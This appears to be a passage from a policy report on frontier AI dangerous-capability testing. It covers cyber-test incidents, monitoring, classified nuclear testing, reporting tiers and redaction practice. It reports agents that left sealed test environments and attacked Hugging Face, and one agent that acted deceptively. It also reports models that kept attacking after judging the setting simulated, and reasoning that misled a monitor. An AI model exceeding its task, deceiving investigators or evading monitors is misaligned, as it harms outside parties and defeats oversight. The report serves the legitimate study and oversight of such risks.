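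Repeating a cyber test adds risk because a rare failure has more chances to happen, whereas the added risk in repeating a biological trial comes from exposing more people to dangerous knowledge. If 1 cyber run in 10,000 led to a breach, a developer could watch hundreds of runs without seeing one, but 141,006 runs would lead to about 14 breaches.

The people at risk had no connection with the tests, so an ethics board's usual protections for participants would not have covered them. Hugging Face and the software maintainer had never agreed to take part, so a hazard review would have had to consider their interests.

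### What the incidents are evidence of

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of capability than any result from AISI's simulated networks, because the target was a working company with its own security. It still does not measure uplift. Hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, many used exceptional amounts of computing power, they ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public models, and nobody compared them with human attackers.

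The incident also fits poorly with a threat model about misuse, since no one asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is better evidence that capable agents may exceed their instructions while pursuing an assigned task. It is much less clear how often this happens outside difficult hacking tests.

METR and Redwood's investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the period it covered as 7 to 13 July, although agents had reached the internet without permission in May and attacked OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The investigators could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. Readers of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong objected to these limits and to OpenAI's power to redact the report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

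The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had played a small part in the attack. They called one AI analysis substantially misleading because it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Their report is much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, but it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents proved unreliable. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models'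 biased reasoning and their recklessness in pursuing a task.

Anthropic had reported that its newest model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When researchers replayed that run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Realistic tests make such mistakes easier to make. Evaluators fill simulated networks with convincing detail, so a model can't tell from a system's realism alone that it has left the simulation. This partly excuses a model's first error, but not its failure to stop as evidence mounts that the system is real.

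### What stopped, and what had to change

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because training can carry the same risks as testing. OpenAI explains its pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic explains its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

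| Organisation | What it stopped | For how long | Requirements or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Restarted case by case; some still paused on 26 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
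| Anthropic | All cyber evaluations | From 23 July; running again by 31 August | Automatic blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Automatic blocking, with manual review for some environments |
| AISI | All related evaluations, and internal access to the most capable models | No restart date in its post | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks on tasks |

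AISI presented its measures as lasting changes and did not say which had to be in place before testing restarted. OpenAI and Anthropic linked restarting more clearly to new safeguards. That is better than a pause of fixed length, which may end before anyone fixes the problem. But each company judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it continuously so that they can end a run that breaks the rules. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that breaks the rules.

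These precautions reduce the chance of harm but also make the tests less realistic. An explicit instruction to leave outside systems alone may prevent an attack, but evaluators then learn less about what the model would do without that instruction. Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

### Rules before the incidents and after

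The organisations' accounts of the incidents describe no preset rule that would have ended testing when a model went outside its assigned task. All three had security procedures, but these worked only after someone had noticed and understood a problem.

OpenAI had an early chance to stop testing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI closed the known route, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but agents were online again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

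A simple rule could have been enough: if an agent in a sealed test reaches the internet, testing stops until someone has explained how. If the team had applied it in late May, OpenAI would have stopped testing about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule would also have required staff to recognise what they were seeing and given them authority to halt the work.

AISI had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring of the evaluation itself to alert staff. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff then ended every run within an hour.

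Anthropic relied mainly on the test environment being set up correctly, and for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Without OpenAI's disclosure, it might have found its incidents much later. The January breach went undiscovered until August.

The new rules are more specific. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Pausing is therefore the default, but an agent could still act for an hour. Anthropic's monitor is faster because it blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

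Both depend on the monitor recognising the problem. OpenAI found that its current system would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it had studied the incident while improving its monitoring, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. A different monitor, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

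Evaluators can also test how a model behaves before giving it internet access. OpenAI combined ExploitGym's hardest tasks with decoys, which are fake systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. When Anthropic replicated its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

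In Anthropic's replication, however, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse, so even a score of zero would be weak evidence that a model is safe to connect to it. A high score is more useful because it gives evaluators a reason to keep the model offline before anyone outside is at risk.

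## Restricted tests run with governments

Companies could run the cyber tests themselves, even if they failed to contain them. But a company can't mark the answers to some questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because the correct answers are state secrets. Only staff whom a government has cleared to handle classified information can run such a test. Everyone else has to rely on what the government agrees to release.

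### Why the marking is secret

A question can be secret because it reveals which step of a weapons project the government considers hardest, and grading criteria can be secret because they show what separates a workable design from an unworkable one. Marks on individual answers can also reveal secret information. If a company has its model's answers to 20 questions and learns which ones the government marked as right, it has learned up to 20 secret facts, while a total score of 14 out of 20 would reveal much less.

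American law is unusually strict about nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists, even if it did not come from a government file. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* considers whether this could apply to AI models and their outputs. It cites the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources, and whose work the government classified. A chatbot trained on public text could, in principle, produce secret information in the same way. An employee without clearance might not recognise it, and an official who did might not be allowed to tell the company.

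### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

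The public therefore has no scores from these tests and does not know whether Claude ever gave an answer that worried the testers. Anthropic describes no comparison group in its account of the partnership, so the work is best classed as an eval rather than a measure of uplift.

NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, so it had to decide what could safely leave the secure environment. This decision served as a review before release, but not as an independent hazard review, because NNSA had also run the tests.

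Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier that sorts conversations into concerning and benign. NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic wrote hundreds of test prompts based on examples from NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

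### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. On the invented prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. If $h$ is the share that were harmful, the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

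$$1 - 0.052h = 0.962$$

This gives $h \approx 0.73$. In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. With so few prompts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. Even with no false alarms among the 80 benign prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

That uncertainty matters because harmful conversations are much rarer in practice than in the test set. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms to find 9 or 10 real cases. A classifier that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.99% accurate but find none of the harmful ones. The detection and false-alarm rates are therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

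The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts. If they didn't, the classifier may do worse on conversations unlike those prompts.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers' prompts may resemble the invented examples more closely than a real attacker's disguised requests would. Anthropic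 gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. To estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier misses, people would have to search through a large number of unflagged ones.

A 5.2% miss rate is less serious if the company acts on what the classifier catches. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of being missed, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 66% chance of getting at least one conversation past the classifier. But the classifier would flag about 19 of the 20, which would give Anthropic ample reason to investigate the account.

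Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Phillips case weakens this argument, because a capable reader can sometimes assemble secret information from public sources. But Khlaaf is right that the classifier's existence does not show that Claude was ever dangerous. The classifier's accuracy score measures how well it agrees with NNSA's labels, and only people who have seen the classified findings can judge how much harm it might prevent.

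### Britain's tests and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models for chemical and biological risks. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it listed the development of chemical and biological weapons among the institute's main concerns. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that AISI was to assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. AISI can therefore draw on government expertise in these weapons, as Anthropic drew on NNSA's nuclear expertise.

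AISI has disclosed more about its biological findings than NNSA has about its nuclear ones. In December 2025, it reported that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as people who had only the internet, but it did not publish the protocols. The finding measures uplift, with the usual limits of a written-plan trial. AISI's chemical and biological team also studies whether a model's success on a computer leads to success in experiments, including for specialised models that design biological molecules.

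In October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI committed £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic committed up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute expertise and models.

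Despite its name, the lab may do little testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities. The government's description, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, includes no planned tests and lists the lab's first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times reports a second objective, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's text includes only the broader aim of strengthening resilience to biological risks, including AI-enabled ones.

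AISI is likely to remain the main British tester. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the lab's funding package also included an extra £120 million for AISI. Leaving most testing to AISI would be sensible, because up to two-thirds of the lab's initial support comes from two companies whose models it would have to judge.

### The American centre in 2026

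The main American counterpart to AISI is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test models before release and in classified environments, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

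The centre's position has since become less secure. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

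CAISSI still publishes some work. In October 2026 it helped write public guidance on incidents in AI training and testing, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes. But general guidance does not replace reports on particular models.

The arrangements are also voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre lacks permanent legal standing. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a serious dispute with the government. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Testing that depends on goodwill could end for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

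A separate process covers advanced cyber capabilities. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

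### Four possible outputs

A restricted test can produce several kinds of output, and the smallest one that is adequate depends on the decision to be made.

| Output | Decision it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether a fixed rule applies, such as a request for early government access | How close the model came to the threshold |
| Risk band | How strong the safeguards and security around a model should be | Which capability or weakness caused the rating |
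| List of weaknesses | What the developer should repair before release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Safeguard built from the findings | Which conversations to block or review | How dangerous the model would be without it |

The NSA director's decision is pass or fail, which suits a rule with a single consequence, but a developer can't tell from a pass whether its next model is likely to fail. A risk band gives more warning. If a model moves from the lowest of four bands to the third, its developer can start strengthening its security before a later model reaches the fourth. The developer still would not know which behaviour to correct.

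Engineers need the list of weaknesses to make repairs, but it is also the most dangerous of the four outputs to leak because it shows an attacker where the defences fail. Anthropic has used this kind of output with the American and British testers. It gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores and kept in daily contact during critical phases, so they could find complex weaknesses that a single evaluation might have missed.

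NNSA's indicators led to the fourth kind of output, in this case a classifier. It can protect the public without its users or most of the company's staff learning what the government found. The classifier has to be protected too, because someone who stole the indicators would know which signs to avoid. An official couldn't decide whether to release the model from the classifier alone, and would also need at least a risk band for the model with the classifier in place.

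### Checking a secret result

Outsiders cannot repeat a restricted test, inspect its questions or check its marking. They also cannot tell whether officials softened a finding to help a company or exaggerated one to justify more control. Honest mistakes are harder to find too, because few people can read a classified answer key.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the June order because the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The article proposes a second cleared reviewer, drawn from the federally funded research centres that already work on classified projects, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they have secure facilities and technical staff. But they depend on government sponsors, so they would be better at catching technical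 mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

A second reviewer would be more useful to the public if the agencies published how often the two reviewers agreed. For example, if a second team marked 50 answers without seeing the first team's marks and agreed on 48, readers would have some reason to trust the marking without learning what any answer contained. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. They also suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while publishing redacted summaries for everyone else.

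An agency could keep its questions secret and still publish the threat model, the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the effort spent on elicitation and a few harmless sample questions. Outside scientists could then object to a weak design before anyone relied on the results. American practice has moved away from this kind of disclosure. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

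A result should also state what access the testers had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
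| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

These levels describe what testers may see of the model and are independent of their security clearance. An official cleared for nuclear secrets may still have only AL1 access. Removing a model's safeguards helps at any level, but testers who can also retrain the model are more likely to discover abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal.

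A very short test also gives only weak evidence for ruling out a capability, even when the testers are experts. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency could publish both the access level and the number of days without revealing anything about weapons.

Wider access creates risks, because a tester could leak a company's secrets or misuse a model that has no safeguards. Technical methods may help both sides keep their secrets. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. One such method is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where a government's questions could be run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's material.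 A second reviewer would still have to examine the questions and the marking, because the enclave would not show outsiders that the questions were good or the marking correct.

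## Deciding what to publish: the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

Unless a government classifies their results, most evaluators have to decide for themselves which details would help outsiders check a result and which would help an attacker. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a scheme for making that decision in biological evaluations, based on discussions with experts and its member companies.

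### Who may see what

The scheme assigns each kind of information to one of three reporting tiers. Italics in the table mark items that may move to a different tier depending on the result.

| Reporting tier | Readers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, participants' background, *models tested*, *example tasks*, *analysis method*, *main findings*, full methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations |
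| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors | *Full threat models*, detailed methods, *detailed interpretation of results*, *techniques for enhancing the model* |
| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | *Specific weaknesses of a model*, training data, private datasets |

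The Forum wants information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that sharing it will do no harm. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED Canada, takes the opposite default in its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It advises evaluators to be as open as possible, with exceptions such as hazardous datasets and ways past safeguards. The two agree on most clear cases but could differ over a detail whose danger nobody can judge. The Forum would withhold it, while ISED Canada would lean towards publishing it. The Forum's caution makes sense for a model's weaknesses, which can't be taken back once published, but less so for a trial's sample size or margin of error, which would give an attacker almost no help.

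The Forum's members are AI developers, who may have commercial reasons to withhold information. Its scheme keeps training data private partly because they could be misused and partly because they are proprietary, so readers cannot tell which reason applied when the data are missing.

The Forum gives conflicting advice on whether to name a public model with a serious, unrepaired weakness. It says evaluators should not publish a model's name if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk, but also that they should name a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can respond. The Forum would allow evaluators to share a weakness more widely once the developer has repaired it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it works badly for an open-weight model, because a repair doesn't reach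 copies people have already downloaded.

The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or share them only within trusted networks. That is too strict for trials with harmless stand-in tasks. Active Site published its trial's success criteria and statistical plan, and without them outsiders could not have seen that the trial could detect only large effects.

### Claims that a model lacks a capability

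Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to be more open across all the categories when they make an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But a developer that finds a dangerous capability might publish little more than the overall risk level.

Their better argument is that outsiders need to examine the claim. When such a claim is wrong, the cause is usually something an outsider could spot in a detailed report, such as weak elicitation or a pass mark that is too easy.

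Their other argument, that there is less to hide, is only partly true. If a model fails a question about a dangerous pathogen, its answer is probably safe to publish, but the question and the correct answer are no less hazardous. Elicitation techniques that failed on this model may work on the next one. The case for openness is therefore strongest for the threat model, the pass mark, the scores and the amount of effort spent on elicitation.

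### What a gap in a report gives away

If a developer publishes a detail only when it is reassuring, readers can infer from its absence that the result was alarming. The Forum does not discuss this problem, and the argument in the rest of this subsection is this report's own inference from the Forum's rules.

Suppressing some scores can still reveal them. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of questions on five topics, the developer publishes the score for any topic on which the model did worse than experts and withholds the others. The public report gives an overall score of 40% and scores of 30%, 25%, 35% and 30% for four topics. A reader who knows the rule can tell that the model did at least as well as the experts on the fifth topic, so an attacker would know which topic to ask the model about. The reader can also work out that the fifth score is 80%, because five scores with an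 average of 40 add up to 200 and the four published ones add up to 120.

Leaving out the overall score prevents the calculation, but the gap is still informative. If $a$ is the share of results that are alarming, all of which the developer withholds, and $w$ is the share of reassuring results that it withholds for other reasons, then

$$P(\text{alarming} \mid \text{withheld}) = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)w}$$

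If 10% of results are alarming and the developer withholds all of them, along with 5% of the reassuring ones, a withheld result is alarming about 69% of the time. This falls to 18% if the developer withholds half of the reassuring results, and to 10% if it withholds all of them, which is what the reader would have assumed without knowing the result was withheld.

A developer can get the same protection by choosing the report's format before testing and keeping to it whatever the results. It might publish a risk band for every model and send all topic scores to a trusted network. But this also hides reassuring details from the public, even when the developer needs them to support a claim that a model lacks a capability.

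The developer could solve most of this by announcing two report formats beforehand, a long one for models below the danger threshold and a short one for models above it. The choice of format would then reveal only which side of the threshold the model was on, which the developer publishes anyway. The long format would have to include every topic score, even high ones, because omissions would otherwise reveal information again. If any topic score might be too dangerous to publish, both public formats should exclude all topic scores.

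Timing needs the same treatment, because if reassuring reports come out after two weeks and alarming ones after three months, readers can infer an alarming result from the delay. ISED Canada comes closest to this point when it advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information they share, though its concern is that readers could work out how to bypass safeguards.

### What three model reports left out

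The Forum's tiers indicate who may see a detail, but not how much detail a good public report needs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological question tests. The criteria cover the threat model, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, the baseline and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

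STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a full score does not mean that a test was good or a model safe. A developer could describe a badly designed test perfectly, but the description would let readers see the flaws in the design.

Under one criterion, developers should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Under another, they should give an example question with an answer. McCaslin and colleagues show how to do this for a hazardous question by blacking out the pathogen, the key details and roughly 1,050 words of the answer. Readers still learn the kind of task, the length of a good answer and the question's difficulty, which is about average for the test.

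A developer loses no points for omitting a hazardous detail if it confirms in the report that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. This is better than an unexplained omission, but how much better depends on the statement. A statement that the party read the document and found that it supports the developer's conclusion is worth much more than one that only confirms receipt.

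STREAM and the Forum disagree about how much detail on elicitation to publish. STREAM asks developers to describe their techniques publicly in enough detail for readers to interpret the scores. The Forum would share the details only within trusted networks because they could help someone misuse the model, though it concedes that many experts would make them public. It suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach instead. But hours are a poor measure of quality, since a team can spend a month on techniques that don't work. When a developer claims that a model can't do something, an independent statement that the elicitation was competent would be more useful than the number of hours.

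Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were partly satisfied by at least one, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what findings would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

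The risk of releasing hazardous information explains few of these gaps. Only weeks or months earlier, the Forum, to which all three developers belong, had recommended publishing an example question, with redactions if necessary. The Gemini report also left out human experts' scores, although other researchers had already published them. When Reed and colleagues added the missing scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on three more. The comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) favors the model because the experts took the test in a harder format.

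The format also mattered for o3. OpenAI used an early version of VCT in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. In SecureBio's harder multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. This improvement was real but didn't show up in the easier format, so a reader of the o3 report alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. OpenAI wasn't concealing the improvement, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended format only later.

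The review covers only three reports, all from before STREAM existed, and all three reviewers had worked on the standard. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most evaluations independently and by inviting the companies to object. The results are good evidence about those reports, but they don't show how developers report tests in late 2026.

### Who decides on redactions

SecureBio's rules for its own reports build on AEF-1, a standard for independent testers that it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio withholds a detail as hazardous if it falls within the part of the BioTIER benchmark, also SecureBio's, that models should refuse to answer, or if consultation with representatives of universities, civil society and governments supports withholding it.

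BioTIER was the source of the refusal rates for Beam and Kimi K3 in Reflection's report. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a set of 542 prompts by 15 specialists with doctorates. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The prompts fall into three groups:

| BioTIER group | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
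| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No general user; specially vetted biosecurity experts may have access to test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first two groups form the refusal set. The last group includes harmless questions about risky subjects, which help show what falls on the safe side of the boundary. The groups correspond loosely to the Forum's private, trusted and public tiers, so in principle SecureBio could withhold a detail from the public but share it with verified researchers.

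Marshall and colleagues built the benchmark to judge chatbots' answers, and it has limits as a guide to redaction. It covers biology but not chemical or nuclear weapons. It also can't detect attention hazards, because a sentence such as "this model answers nearly everything" contains no biology. An outside opinion would be a useful check because SecureBio wrote the prompts, runs the tests and decides on the redactions, but its rules let it rely on the benchmark alone.

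Refusal scores also need a date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added a filter to the service without changing the model's name. A report that gives only the name and score could be outdated within weeks, and readers couldn't tell.

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If they could, readers would learn little from a favourable report, because the developer might have removed the bad results. A company could still misuse the exception for business information by claiming that the way its safeguard failed is a trade secret. SecureBio limits this risk by keeping control of the analysis and wording.

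SecureBio must also say whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. Readers then know whether they can judge the conclusions on the published evidence or should look for someone who has seen the rest. For example, a report might conclude that a model is dangerous but publish only its mediocre scores. Readers would be less likely to dismiss that conclusion as a mistake if they knew it depended partly on evidence they couldn't see.

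### Controlled access to the data

Evaluators can also withhold data from the public but let approved scientists examine them. A Microsoft study of protein design, published in *Science* in October 2025, used this approach. The researchers had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA sellers' screening software failed to flag them.

The project began in 2023 with a paper for a workshop. A White House biosecurity official who attended told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The researchers worked confidentially with the DNA companies for ten months and delayed publication until the repairs were widely used. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that the updated software can flag the redesigned proteins. Because the proteins were never made, nobody knows how many would have been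 harmful.

The researchers then asked government agencies and biosecurity groups what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that some wanted full openness so that the work could be reproduced, while others urged restraint. *Science* rejected the first version, which leaned towards restraint, because its description was too vague to reproduce. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, told The Tech that he was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating the work.

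*Science* accepted the paper after the team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to control access to the sensitive material. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Scientists who want access must give their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can release material more widely once the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently and arranged for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

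This is a much better check than asking readers to trust Microsoft. A qualified critic can repeat the work, and Microsoft can't deny the critic access on its own. The confidentiality agreement could still make criticism harder, because a scientist who found a mistake might be unable to publish the details that prove it. The public also has to trust the committee to admit critics as readily as supporters.

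The same system could work for the written plans from an uplift trial or for participants' conversations with a model. SecureBio already restricts access to BioTIER itself, sharing it on request with AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers.

### Proving later what was already known

An evaluator can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that it already held a finding, without revealing the finding now. The evaluator runs the written finding through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly recover a long, unpredictable text from the string or find a different text that produces the same string. When the evaluator releases the text, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the strings match.

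A short or predictable text needs extra protection. If the text is just a test score from 0% to 100% with one decimal place, there are only 1,001 possibilities, and a reader could hash them all in a moment to see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number $r$ to the message $m$ before applying the hash function $H$:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

It publishes $c$ straight away and keeps $r$ secret until it releases $m$.

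Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Before Anthropic tells a project's maintainers about a flaw, the entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows its severity. Anthropic adds the software's name only when the period for private repair ends. This delay is sensible because developers had repaired only 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 reported flaws.

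The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or first listed the hash. An entry therefore proves only that Anthropic had the text by the time somebody else could see the hash. An independent archive that saved a copy of the ledger every day would provide dates that did not depend on Anthropic's word.

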